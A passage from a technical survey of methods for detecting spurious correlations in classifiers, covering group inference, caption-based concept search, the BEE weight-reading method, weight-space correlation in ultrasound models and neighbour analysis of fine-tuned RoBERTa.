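CHORD repeats this calculation with embeddings from other pretrained models, in which the same spurious feature may stand out more clearly. It then returns to the original model and rescales the embedding to shrink the difference between the outliers and the rest of their class. Outliers that move back to their own class become candidates for the minority group, and CHORD gives them more weight when it retrains the last layer. Li and colleagues report that, on the four standard benchmarks, CHORD had the highest worst-group accuracy among the methods they compared that use no labels for the spurious feature.

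### Every subset has the same correlation

These group-inference methods can only sort the examples they are given. If a correlation holds for every example in the dataset, it also holds in every subset. Reweighting then fails as it does for GroupDRO, whether the weights come from errors, losses, blurring or distances between embeddings.

The methods will usually flag some examples even when the data contain no counterexamples. If we deleted the 240 counterexamples from Waterbirds and the flip rates for the other images stayed the same, Kumar's test would still flag about 293 images, all showing birds on their usual backgrounds. Training on them more often might help with difficult photographs, but not with the shortcut. JTT's poor result on the reduced Waterbirds set is consistent with this.

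EVaLS has the same difficulty when choosing settings, because its inferred environments can't differ in the strength of a correlation that is complete in all of them. Li and colleagues state a corresponding assumption for CHORD, that most examples in each class follow one pattern and a smaller set violates it. When the correlation is complete, that smaller set is empty, so any outliers CHORD finds are unusual for some other reason.

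Kumar's flip rate might be somewhat informative even without counterexamples. If blurring almost never changed a model's predictions, the model would probably be relying on coarse features. These include the background, but also the bird's outline and colour, so the flip rate alone couldn't distinguish a shortcut from a reasonable way to recognise birds. Kumar did not test this use.

### Looking for concepts that are common in one class

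Another approach is to search the dataset, without using the model, for concepts that appear much more often in one class than in the others. Missing counterexamples don't hinder this search, because a perfect correlation is the easiest kind to see in the data.

Zhao, Kumano and Yamasaki (2024), in *Language-guided Detection and Mitigation of Unknown Dataset Bias*, caption every training image and ask GPT-4 to pick out words that are common in the captions of one class. Păduraru and colleagues call this method Lg. CLIP then checks each word $w$ against the images $\chi_c$ of class $c$. With $S(w, \chi_c)$ as the average similarity between the word and those images, and $C$ as the number of classes, the class-specificity score is

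$$S_{\text{specific}}(w, \chi_c) = S(w, \chi_c) - \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{c' \neq c} S(w, \chi_{c'})$$

The check uses the word's average similarity to one class minus its average similarity to the others. Without it, the top words for both waterbirds and landbirds included "biological species" and "bird". With it, Lg returned "beach", "lake", "water", "seagull" and "pond" for waterbirds, and "forest", "woods", "rainforest", "tree branch" and "tree" for landbirds.

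Lg found the backgrounds without any information from a trained classifier. Its list also included "seagull", which is a waterbird and therefore a poor example of a spurious feature. On CelebA, the list for blond hair included "blonde hair", which is the label itself. Someone still has to sort the words into core and spurious features.

SpLiCE, a 2024 method that Păduraru and colleagues use as a comparison, doesn't need captions. It approximates each CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of a few words from a large vocabulary. A photograph of a duck on a lake might be represented by "duck", "lake" and "reeds". Averaging the weights over a class's images summarizes what they contain, and a word with a high weight in only one class is a candidate for a spurious correlation.

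Both methods can detect a feature only if it is described in words. Zhao and colleagues note that captions seldom mention hair length, so Lg would probably miss a correlation between hair length and gender. They could ask the captioning model about hair length, but only if they already suspected that it mattered.

Neither method shows whether a model has learned the correlation. Sagawa and colleagues used standard training and GroupDRO to produce very different models from the same Waterbirds images, and Lg would return the same words for both. Results on CelebA also depend on the model. Yang, Nushi and colleagues dropped the dataset from their experiments because the CLIP models they studied were no less accurate on blond men, although other models do badly on that group.

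Zhao and colleagues showed that their keywords are useful for training. They used CLIP to sort the training images by keyword, then trained a model with GroupDRO on the resulting groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, slightly above the 88.7% they measured with the true group labels. The experiment used the ordinary training set, which contains the counterexamples GroupDRO needs.

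### Averages hide rare features

Class averages also make rare features hard to find. Suppose a word has CLIP similarity $a$ to images that show a certain feature and a lower similarity $b$ to images that don't. If the feature appears in a share $q_1$ of one class and $q_2$ of the other, the class-specificity score is

$$(q_1 - q_2)(a - b)$$

In ordinary Waterbirds, $q_1 - q_2$ is 0.9 for the background, and it is 1 when the correlation is complete. It is only 0.01 for a feature that appears in 1% of one class and never in the other. Ordinary differences between the classes could easily produce a larger score. Choosing keywords by frequency has the same problem, since a word in 1% of the captions is unlikely to be among the most common.

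Such rare features can still matter. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, found that a handful of examples can be enough for a model to learn one. They used three standard sets of small images, each with at least 50,000 training examples in ten classes. In each experiment, they chose a target class and added an artificial pattern, such as a small square or faint random noise, to a few of its training images. No image from any other class had the pattern, so the data contained no counterexamples.

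To find out whether the network had learned the pattern, they added it to test images and measured how the predictions changed. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the target class $c$ for image $x$, and let $x'$ be the same image with the pattern added. Their "spurious score" is the share of test images for which

$$f_c(x') - f_c(x) > \epsilon$$

They set $\epsilon$ to one divided by the number of classes, so with ten classes an image counts if the pattern raises the probability of the target class by more than 10 percentage points. For the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly as the number of altered training images went from zero to three, in all six combinations of dataset and target class that they highlight. In some cases one altered image was enough. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had higher scores than small local ones.

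Accuracy on the ordinary test images hardly changed because none contained the pattern, but it fell significantly when the team added the pattern to every test image. In a class of 6,000 images, three altered ones would make $q_1 - q_2$ only 0.0005. A feature can therefore be too rare to noticeably affect test accuracy or class averages and still change predictions when it appears.

These patterns were artificial, and a pretrained model may not pick up a rare natural feature as easily. But some evidence suggests that natural features can have the same effect. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri cite a case from Leino and Fredrikson in which a classifier's training data included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

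Checking images one at a time avoids the averaging problem. *MAVias* (Sarridis, 2025) uses pretrained models to tag the contents of each image and keeps the tags that are irrelevant to its class. For a photograph of a dog, these might include a driveway, a car and grass. *MAVias* then trains a new model to be insensitive to such features. Tagging each image preserves rare features, but it produces a great many candidates, and the tags don't show which of them an existing model uses.

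Finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature requires testing the model. *Classifier to Bias* (Guimard, 2025) uses a language model to propose possible biases from a description of the task alone, then retrieves images from elsewhere to estimate whether the classifier has them. These images can include combinations of features and labels that the original dataset lacks. However, the method can only test for biases that the language model proposes, and it may miss a feature peculiar to one dataset, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of its scans.

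The table compares the main approaches when only the original dataset is available.

| Approach | Input needed | Names a feature? | Checks that the model learned it? | Under complete correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from mistakes (B2T) | Trained model, labelled validation images, captioning model, CLIP | Yes | Partly, through the model's errors | Few or no relevant errors to describe |
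| Accuracy gaps | Trained model, labelled images, object detector, human judgement | Yes | Partly, by comparing accuracy with and without the object | No images without the object, so no gap to compute |
| Group inference (JTT, EVaLS, perturbation test, CHORD) | Labelled training images and a trained model; JTT also uses some group labels | No | Partly, since the signal comes from a model but has no known feature attached | Flags examples that are unusual for other reasons |
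| Dataset statistics (Lg, SpLiCE) | Labelled images and CLIP; Lg also needs captions and a language model | Yes | No | Can still name a common feature, but may miss rare ones |

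## Reading a classifier's weights against named concepts

Dataset statistics can reveal a suspicious feature without showing that a model uses it. *WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) proposed comparing the names of such features with the model's weights. This works because CLIP and similar models embed pictures and phrases in the same space, so a weight vector trained on pictures can lie closer to some phrases than to others. If the landbird weights lie close to "forest", the classifier probably favours "landbird" whenever a picture shows a forest. Finding this out doesn't require a counterexample, such as a picture of a duck in a forest. The team later renamed the method BEE (Bridging Explainability and Embeddings) and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

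### Training a probe from the class names

BEE trains a linear probe on the embeddings of a pretrained model $M$. Păduraru and colleagues used CLIP for images and mGTE, a text-embedding model, for comments. The weight vector of each class $k$ starts at the embedding of the class name:

$$w_k^0 = M(\text{name}_k)$$

Before training, the probe picks the class whose name has the embedding closest to the image's, as CLIP does when it classifies without task-specific training. Embeddings and weights are scaled to length one, so the product $w_k \cdot z$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Multiplying this cosine by $\tau = 100$ gives the scores that are converted to probabilities.

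The loss determines where the weights move from there. If we leave aside class balancing and the optimiser's adjustments, one training step changes $w_k$ in proportion to

$$\sum_i \left(\mathbb{1}[y_i = k] - p_k(x_i)\right) z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $x_i$, the bracketed indicator is 1 if the image belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability the probe currently gives to class $k$. If the probe gives a waterbird image a waterbird probability of about one half, the image moves the waterbird weights towards its embedding, whereas a landbird image with that probability moves them away from its embedding. Since the embedding of a duck on a lake represents the lake as well as the duck, the waterbird weights move towards lakes. Images of ducks in forests would partly cancel this movement, but a dataset without counterexamples contains none.

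If a probe is equally unsure about every image in two balanced classes, the sum is proportional to one class's average embedding minus the other's. BEE is therefore more similar than it may seem to Lg and SpLiCE, which compare class averages. But in BEE, images stop affecting the weights once the probe classifies them confidently, so the final weights depend on which features helped to lower the loss.

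### Extracting and filtering concepts

The team next builds a list of phrases to compare with the weights. For image datasets, they caption the training images and run a keyword extractor on the captions. For comments, they run the extractor directly on the text. They keep the top 256 phrases at each of two length settings, three words and five words.

Many of these phrases mention the class itself, as in "bird sitting on a boat". The team gives each phrase to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a description of the classes, and instructs it to delete any instance of them, which leaves "boat" in this example. The team discards any answer containing words that were not in the original phrase. It then uses WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, to remove class words that the model missed. For Waterbirds, the user supplies the word "bird", and the WordNet filter deletes all narrower terms,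 such as "pelican", and all broader ones.

The remaining phrases are the class-neutral concepts. There were 294 for Waterbirds, 280 for CelebA, 587 for CivilComments and 368,170 for ImageNet, where the team used only WordNet.

### The score, with three classes

BEE scores each class-neutral concept $c$ for each class $k$ with the trained weights:

$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'} \cdot M(c)$$

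This is the concept's similarity to class $k$ minus its smallest similarity to any class. The subtraction removes the similarity that the concept has to all classes equally. The second column below gives invented similarities between the concept "firefighter" and the three classes of a classifier. The smallest is 0.05, for peafowl.

| Class | Similarity to "firefighter" | Minus the smallest similarity | Minus the largest among the other classes |
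|---|---|---|---|
| Fire truck | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Ambulance | 0.26 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Peafowl | 0.05 | 0 | −0.25 |

The third column shows BEE's score. "Firefighter" is close to two classes and scores high for both. The last column uses a different formula for the same method, taken from the team's blog post, bit-ml's *BEE Aware of Spuriousness*. This formula subtracts the concept's largest similarity to any other class, so a concept scores high only if it is close to just one class, and "firefighter" almost drops off the fire-truck list.

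The choice of formula affects the ImageNet results. "Crochet blanket" scores 0.342 for the class "doormat" and 0.225 for "crossword", presumably because crocheted squares look like a grid. Under the blog's formula it could score at most −0.117 for "crossword" and would drop off that class's list. "Crayons" appears on the lists for both "eraser" and "ballpoint pen". The published formula seems better for finding harmful cues, because a firefighter who raises the scores for both fire trucks and ambulances can still make the classifier miss a peafowl in the same image. The blog's formula is better for finding cues that decide between two similar classes. With only two classes, both formulas rank the concepts in the same order, so the choice doesn't affect the benchmark results below.

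In effect, BEE runs the image classifier on a phrase as though it were a picture. On Waterbirds, "water" scores 0.106 for "waterbird". Multiplied by 100, this is a lead of 10.6 over "landbird", which would make the prediction practically certain if a picture had exactly the same embedding as the word. Real pictures don't. If adding water to a picture moves its embedding by $\Delta z$, the waterbird's lead changes by

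$$\tau\,(w_{\text{water}} - w_{\text{land}}) \cdot \Delta z$$

where the two weight vectors are those of the waterbird and landbird classes. BEE's score predicts this change well only if $\Delta z$ points in roughly the same direction as $M(\text{"water"})$. CLIP's embeddings of pictures and of text occupy somewhat separate regions, so the match is imperfect. The team tried moving the two regions closer together, which made their results slightly worse in a test described below.

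An earlier method, DrML (Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also uses an image classifier to classify text. As Păduraru and colleagues describe it, a person writes a list of texts that combine classes with possible cues and looks for those that the classifier gets wrong. With BEE, nobody has to guess the combinations beforehand.

### Cutting off the list

Every concept has a score, so BEE needs a rule for how many to report. It sorts a class's scores from highest to lowest, smooths them with a moving average over $r$ neighbours and draws a straight line from the first smoothed score to the last. The cut falls where the curve lies furthest below this line:

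$$m_k = \lfloor r/2 \rfloor + \arg\max_i \left( \bar{s}_1 - i\,\frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_p}{p-1} - \bar{s}_i \right)$$

Here $\bar{s}_1, \dots, \bar{s}_p$ are the smoothed scores, and the first term corrects for the smoothing. Suppose six concepts have scores 0.30, 0.28, 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, with no smoothing. The line passes through 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The curve is furthest below the line at the third concept, where the gap is 0.08, so BEE keeps the first three concepts.

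The rule adapts to each class, but it only finds a bend in a curve. A classifier with no learned shortcut would still have some top-ranked concepts, and its curve would probably still bend somewhere. The rule does not estimate how many reported concepts are false alarms. bit-ml recommends treating the listed concepts as candidates and checking each one by adding it to inputs and seeing whether the predictions change.

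### Concepts found on the benchmarks

The table shows the concepts from Păduraru and colleagues' comparison of BEE with B2T and Lg. B2T describes a model's mistakes, and Lg searches the captions of each class.

| Class | BEE | B2T | Lg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | forest, bamboo, ground, field, log, grass, tree | forest, woods, tree, branch | forest, woods, rainforest, tree branch, tree |
| Waterbird | swimming, water, lake, flying, boat, lifeguard, pond | ocean, beach, surfer, boat, dock, water, lake | beach, lake, water, seagull, pond |
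| Dark hair | hat, man, actor, dark, person, large, shirt | man, male | man, man wearing sunglasses, young man, black hair, actor |
| Blond hair | none | none | blonde hair, actress, model, woman long hair |

On Waterbirds, all three methods found the backgrounds. BEE's full list has 43 of the 294 candidates and includes "bamboo forest", one of the backgrounds that Sagawa and colleagues pasted behind the birds. Lg finds the forests and lakes without using a classifier, so these lists alone give little evidence about whether reading the weights adds anything.

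The CelebA list is harder to interpret. It contains "man", the known spurious feature, but "man" and "large" have the same score to three decimal places (0.123), and "person" scores slightly higher than either. The scores may contain an offset that favours dark hair for almost any phrase. CLIP's text embeddings share a large common component, so if the dark-hair weights are closer to it than the blond-hair weights are, every phrase scores higher for dark hair. Such an offset would also explain why BEE found no concepts for blond hair, so that empty list is weak evidence that feminine features do not affect the classifier. SpLiCE did no better on CelebA. Its list for blond hair included "turban", "tennis" and "beard", and its list for dark hair included "amy", "kate" and "cyclist".

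Of these methods, only BEE had results on CivilComments. Its list for offensive comments begins with "hypocrisy", "troll", "silly" and "hate", and its longer list for other comments begins with "allowing", "work", "made" and "talk". No concept on the offensive list names a gender, religion or ethnic group, although such mentions are the benchmark's spurious feature. The closest concepts on the list for other comments are "beliefs" and "built at that parish". Calling someone a troll is an insult, so the classifier may be right to use that word.

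### Adding the concepts to prompts

To test the concepts, Păduraru and colleagues followed B2T and added them to the prompts of a classifier without task-specific training. Each class gets one prompt for every concept, including those found for the other class, such as "a photo of a waterbird in the forest" and "a photo of a landbird in the forest". The classifier picks the class of the single prompt closest to the image. With suitable prompts, an image of a duck in a forest has a description that fits both the bird and the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

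| Prompts | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 35.2% (84.2%) | 72.8% (87.7%) | 33.1% (80.2%) |
| With B2T's concepts | 48.1% (86.1%) | 72.8% (88.0%) | – |
| With SpLiCE's concepts | 48.1% (82.5%) | 67.2% (90.2%) | – |
| With Lg's concepts | 46.1% (85.9%) | 50.6% (87.2%) | – |
| With BEE's concepts | 50.3% (86.3%) | 73.1% (85.7%) | 53.2% (71.0%) |

BEE has the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, but it leads B2T by only 2.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA. Changing details of the procedure affects accuracy by about as much. On Waterbirds, BEE's result fell to 49.5% when GPT-3.5 did the filtering instead of Llama, to 48.7% when the team reduced the gap between picture and text embeddings, and to 46.3% when they kept the top 30 concepts instead of setting the cutoff at the bend in the curve.

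A more basic limitation is that the test measures a different classifier. BEE reads the concepts from the weights of a trained probe, but the test adds them to prompts for the pretrained model without the probe. A gain shows that the concepts describe something that leads the pretrained model to misclassify these images, but not that the probe learned to rely on them.

The test shows how strongly CLIP responds to a named background. When the team's prompts paired each class only with the concepts BEE had linked to it, such as waterbirds with lakes and landbirds with forests, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 16.7%. With only the opposite pairings, it was 34.7%. The prompts help when they pair each class with both kinds of background.

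The gain of 20 points on CivilComments came with a 9-point drop in average accuracy. The new prompts may simply have made the classifier more willing to call a comment offensive, which would raise accuracy on the groups of toxic comments and lower it on the others. The original prompt was also only the class name, such as "offensive", while the new ones were phrases like "an offensive comment about hypocrisy". Some of the gain could therefore come from the words "comment about" rather than the concepts.

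The team also tested a trained model on the ordinary Waterbirds data, measuring how an image's loss varied with its similarity to each concept. Loss and similarity were highly correlated after one pass of standard training, and the correlation was weaker when GroupDRO used groups built from BEE's concepts. This ties the concepts more closely to the behaviour of a trained classifier, but it relies on the counterexamples in the data.

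### Penalising the concepts without minority groups

The most relevant test removes the minority groups. Păduraru and colleagues trained the probe on the reduced data and also repeated the concept search on them, according to the instructions for their code, so the concepts did not come from a dataset with counterexamples. They then trained a new probe with a penalty that pushes all classes towards equal similarity to each concept. For a concept $b$ and $N$ classes, the penalty is

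$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(b) = \frac{\tau^2}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left( w_k \cdot M(b) - \bar{a}_b \right)^2$$

where $\bar{a}_b$ is the average similarity of the class weights to the concept. The total loss is the standard loss plus 0.1 times the average penalty over all the concepts found.

Suppose "water" has a similarity of 0.20 to the waterbird weights and 0.10 to the landbird weights. The average is 0.15, both similarities differ from it by 0.05, and the penalty is $10{,}000 \times 0.0025 = 25$. With two classes, the penalty always equals $\tau^2/4$ times the square of BEE's score, so this training directly lowers BEE's scores. The probe can still use the bird, as long as the direction for "bill" or "webbed foot" differs from the direction for "water".

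Penalising any set of words might help a little, so the team also tried penalising random class-neutral concepts and, on the image datasets, the concepts found by Lg.

| Concepts in the penalty | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Found by Lg | 50.4% | 8.3% | – |
| Found by BEE | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

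On Waterbirds and CivilComments, BEE's concepts clearly did better than random concepts and than standard training, which reached 43.2% and 18.6%. Average accuracy also rose, from 72.7% to 79.8% on Waterbirds and from 49.9% to 57.5% on CivilComments. This is better evidence than the prompting test, because the penalty changes the probe's weights along the named directions and the probe then makes fewer mistakes on groups absent from its training data. The lead over Lg on Waterbirds also suggests that the weights contain information that the captions do not. The comparison with random concepts may understate the effect on Waterbirds, since many of the 294 candidates describe a background and a random selection will include some of them.

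The results are still poor in absolute terms. On Waterbirds, 57.9% is not far above guessing, and 31.3% on CivilComments is worse than guessing. On CelebA the penalty had practically no effect, reaching 10.4% where standard training reached 9.6% with a spread of 1.0 point between runs.

BEE found "man" on the ordinary CelebA data, but penalising such concepts did not remove the shortcut. This may be because the penalty acts only along the directions of the listed phrases, so the probe can still use any other directions in which pictures of men and women differ. Another possible explanation is that the offset in the CelebA scores fills the list with words like "large" that have little to do with gender. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that finding the right word is not always enough to remove a shortcut.

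### From the probe to a fully fine-tuned model

BEE works on linear probes and can't easily be applied directly to a fully fine-tuned network, which is what many people train. Full fine-tuning changes the image embeddings, so they may no longer match the text embeddings. If they don't, comparing class weights with the word "forest" is no longer meaningful. Someone with a fully fine-tuned model would have to train a separate probe on the same data and assume that both learned the same shortcuts.

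Păduraru and colleagues defend the probe as a transparent way to diagnose what a model learns from the data. They rely in part on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding about linear separability. That finding makes it plausible that a linear classifier can pick up the same features as full fine-tuning, but not that it gives them the same weight. Păduraru and colleagues also state that the spurious features they found "persist after full fine-tuning". If that held generally, spurious features found with the probe could be expected in the fine-tuned model too.

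The evidence for this claim is a test with generated images. The team took concepts from a CLIP probe trained on ImageNet, generated pictures that combined them with an unrelated class, such as firefighters with a peafowl, and ran dozens of other ImageNet classifiers on them. Many of these classifiers had all their layers trained on ImageNet, and many lost accuracy when the firefighters appeared, so the cue isn't peculiar to the CLIP probe. But these networks also differ from CLIP in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of full fine-tuning.

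A few pairs in the results do come closer. They use SWAG, a family of pretrained image networks available in two ImageNet versions. According to PyTorch, the library that distributes them, the "linear" version is the original frozen network with a linear classifier trained on top. In the "end-to-end" version, training also changed the network. The table gives accuracy on the correct class for two sizes of network.

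| Network and training | Peafowl alone | Peafowl with firefighters | Bernese mountain dog alone | Dog with shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, linear | 100.0% | 79.2% | 99.9% | 84.6% |
| ViT-B/16, end-to-end | 100.0% | 88.9% | 95.8% | 59.1% |
| ViT-L/16, linear | 100.0% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 72.5% |
| ViT-L/16, end-to-end | 100.0% | 92.1% | 100.0% | 93.3% |

Every network lost accuracy when the cue appeared, so the shortcuts persisted in that sense, but their strength did not transfer consistently. In the smaller network, full fine-tuning roughly halved the accuracy loss from the firefighter cue, from 20.8 to 11.1 points, but more than doubled the loss from the shrimp and pasta cue, from 15.3 to 36.7. The larger network showed the opposite pattern. The accuracy of the CLIP probe in which the team had found the firefighter cue fell much further, from 100% to 5.3%.

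ResNet50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl with firefighters when it used one set of ImageNet-trained weights and 80.1% when it used another. So a BEE list is probably a good source of cues to test in a fully fine-tuned model, but a high score for the probe doesn't mean that model has a serious problem. Some of the errors also have other causes, such as firefighters partly hiding the bird.

### Similarity that training did not create

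Both versions of BEE's score use the final weights $w_k$ and don't subtract the initial weights $w_k^0$, although the blog post defines this difference, $w_k - w_k^0$, and calls it drift. A concept can therefore score high because its name was already close to the class name before training. "Water" is probably close to "waterbird" in any text embedding, since "waterbird" contains it. On ImageNet, the top concept for "coffeemaker" is "kettle sitting on", and a kettle is related to a coffeemaker whether or not the two appear in the same photographs. Subtracting the same score computed with the initial weights would show how much training had added.

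Some concepts score high because they resemble the class. The top concepts for "bald eagle" are "osprey flying" and "osprey". Ospreys look rather like bald eagles, and ImageNet has no class for them, so placing them near bald eagles may be the best a classifier can do. The next concept, "row of american flags", is a much better candidate for a shortcut, but the score doesn't distinguish shortcuts from resemblance.

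Others probably come from ambiguous words. The highest-ranked concept for "ballpoint pen" is "wearing a pilot", a caption fragment. The match is more likely to come from Pilot, a brand of pens, than from photographs of airline crew. A person can easily dismiss such entries, but they mean that the top of a list is not always the most useful part.

### Cues that have no words

Like Lg and SpLiCE, BEE can only report cues on its list of phrases. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captioning models leave out many details of a picture, and the keyword step narrows the list further. A feature in three images out of thousands would probably not produce one of the top 256 phrases, so BEE may miss the rare features that class averages hide, even when those features have affected the weights.

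The embedding can also lose a cue. The team notes that pixel-level details may disappear from the embeddings of a model like CLIP, which mainly represent what a picture is about. If the faint noise patterns that Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri used left no trace in the embedding, a probe could not learn them, and an empty BEE list would be correct for the probe. But a fully fine-tuned model works from the pixels and could still learn the patterns.

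Concept bottleneck models avoid some of these difficulties by including a layer with one unit for each named concept. The last layer predicts the class from these units, so its weights show directly which concepts count towards which class. Someone has to choose the concepts beforehand, and restricting the classifier to them can reduce accuracy. Păduraru and colleagues cite losses of up to 4.97% for a version by Oikarinen and colleagues in which a language model proposes the concepts. The units can also learn shortcuts. A unit for "webbed feet" might respond to water if most webbed feet in its training images were wet, and the last layer's weights would still appear to show that the classifier relies on webbed feet.

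### How the filter decides what is spurious

The weights show that a classifier favours "waterbird" for pictures of swimming, but BEE uses the filter to determine whether that preference is justified. "Swimming" passed the filter because it is not a kind of bird, although swimming is a large part of what distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds.

The output also depends on which language model is used as the filter. From the phrase "yellow and black bird standing", Llama kept "standing" and GPT-3.5 kept "yellow and black standing". Plumage colour is a core feature in the bird task, so with GPT-3.5 as the filter, BEE could report it as spurious. If someone then penalised it, the classifier would lose information it was meant to use.

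Păduraru and colleagues reply that the external models only propose and remove candidates, while the main evidence is the alignment between class weights and concepts, which does not depend on those models. They note that BEE found many new concepts on ImageNet, whereas a filter that removed too much would leave few or trivial ones. They also say they did not see class-related concepts getting through at scale, as would happen if the filter removed too little. Finally, they report that introducing the concepts BEE found consistently made classifiers less accurate, which they take as confirmation that the concepts are spurious.

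The first part of this reply is fair about influence, since the choice of filter doesn't change the weights or any phrase's score. The last part goes too far, because a drop in accuracy shows that a concept affects the predictions, whether or not it belongs to the class. Adding a real fire truck to a photograph of a peafowl would probably also lower the classifier's accuracy on peafowl, even though a fire truck is the core feature of its own class. The osprey and the kettle also suggest that related concepts get past the filter on ImageNet, where it used only WordNet and removed only broader and narrower terms for the class names.

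## Comparing weights and activations across tasks and before and after fine-tuning

BEE needs an embedding space shared by images and phrases, which most networks lack. Other methods compare a network with another model that has the same internal coordinates. That model can be a classifier trained on the same embeddings to recognise a suspected cue, or the network itself before fine-tuning.

### Two classifiers on one embedding

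*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) uses the first option to check whether a medical classifier relies on the scanner that took an image. The main experiments use a network that recognises four standard fetal ultrasound views: head, abdomen, femur and thorax. After training, the network is frozen and a new last layer learns to predict the scanner from the same embeddings. Each view and each scanner then has a weight vector in the same space. If the vectors for "head" and for one scanner point the same way, a change to the embedding that raises one score tends to raise the other.

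The method measures this with a cosine. For view $i$ with weights $w_i$ and scanner $j$ with weights $v_j$,

$$\cos_{ij} = \frac{(P w_i) \cdot (P v_j)}{\lVert P w_i \rVert \, \lVert P v_j \rVert}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the main directions in which the training embeddings vary, using at least 50 directions and enough to cover 99% of the variance. Weights along the other directions hardly affect predictions. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Between unrelated tasks, the cosines formed a narrow peak around zero, which gives a baseline for judging larger values.

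This comparison addresses a weakness of ordinary probing, which can show that an embedding contains a cue but not that the model uses it. In the ultrasound network, the new layer could identify the scanner fairly well (an AUC of 0.914), but its weights had little correlation with those for the views. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) gives another example, a CelebA model trained with GroupDRO. Its worst-group accuracy on hair colour was 86.3%, yet a probe could still recover gender from its embeddings with 92.5% accuracy.

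To test whether the method detects a shortcut, the ultrasound study discarded images until most images of each view came from one scanner:

| View | Voluson S | V830 | E10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 150 | 150 | 658 |
| Head | 150 | 700 | 150 |
| Femur | 700 | 150 | 150 |
| Thorax | 700 | 150 | 150 |

The correlations stayed within the baseline range on a balanced set with 300 images for every pair of view and scanner. They rose on the skewed set, and much more so in a network trained on both tasks at once.

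This is a mild version of the problem, because about 30% of the images of each view still came from other scanners, and femur and thorax shared a scanner. A rule that used only the scanner could classify at most 52% of these images correctly. The network's accuracy stayed close to its level on the full data, about 96%, so it can't have relied on the scanner alone.

The correlation also doesn't show whether the view classifier uses scanner features or the scanner layer uses view features, as *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* acknowledges. The scanner layer learned from the same skewed images, so it may have learned to recognise the V830 by the fetal head. The two sets of weights would then align even if the view classifier ignored the scanner.

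### When the cue and the class always occur together

Deng and colleagues explain this difficulty for a related measure that compares average embeddings instead of trained weights. In Waterbirds, one could define the background direction as the average embedding of images with water minus the average of those with land. The first of these averages is itself a mixture:

$$\mu(\text{water}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{water}) \, \mu(c, \text{water})$$

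where $c$ is the kind of bird. If most images with water show waterbirds, the supposed background direction also contains the difference between the birds. It can therefore align with the class direction even if changing the background has no effect on the embedding. Deng and colleagues conclude that a high value does not prove that a classifier uses the attribute.

The measure is useless when the correlation is complete, because the images with water are then the same as the images of waterbirds. The two directions are therefore identical for any model that separates the classes. Comparing weights fails for the same reason, since a background classifier and a bird classifier would be trained on the same labels under different names.

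One way around this is to train the background classifier on other pictures, such as landscapes with and without lakes. This would require labels for the suspected cue, but no pictures of waterbirds on land. The ultrasound study trained both layers on the same data, so its results don't show how well this would work.

A low correlation is not conclusive either, although the ultrasound study claims that it rules out shortcut learning. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and changing the scanner adds 1 to both. If the second coordinate is very noisy, the scanner layer will have weights close to $(1, 0)$. A view with weights $(0, 1)$ then has a cosine of about zero with the scanner weights, but changing the scanner still raises that view's score by 1.

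The same study examined an existing model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. The model's weights correlated moderately with those for cervical length, a recognised sign of risk, and only weakly with those for the scanner. They correlated strongly with those for birth weight, but the birth-weight layer predicted poorly, so the study dismissed that result as meaningless. The comparison is informative only if the second classifier has learned to recognise its attribute.

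### Words that change their neighbours

Comparing a model with its earlier version doesn't require a list of suspected cues. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for individual words in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using training data filtered so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative.

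They then passed each word in the vocabulary through the model by itself and found the words with the most similar embeddings.

| Word | Some neighbours before fine-tuning | Some neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | disappointing, flawed, fooled |
| book | library, store, material | perfect, remarkable, benefited |

Before fine-tuning, each word's neighbours reflected its meaning. Afterwards, "movie" was close to words of complaint and "book" to words of praise. The last layer could then treat "movie" much as it treated "disappointing".

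To measure the change, the team compared the $K = 100$ nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. With $N_i$ as the $i$-th neighbour and $f^*$ as a reference model's probability that a word is positive, the spurious score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| f^*(N_i^{\text{before}}) - f^*(N_i^{\text{after}}) \right|$$

"Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on an ordinary sample. "Film", which the team had not tied to a label, scored 0.03 in both cases. A word like "excellent" should also score low, because its neighbours are already positive before fine-tuning.

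This test is close to the case without counterexamples, since no training review with "movie" was positive. The model was 95.7% accurate on test reviews filtered in the same way. On reviews that contained the two words without the artificial link, it was 53.3% accurate, little better than guessing. The neighbours revealed the problem without those reviews, although the reference model was trained on unfiltered data.

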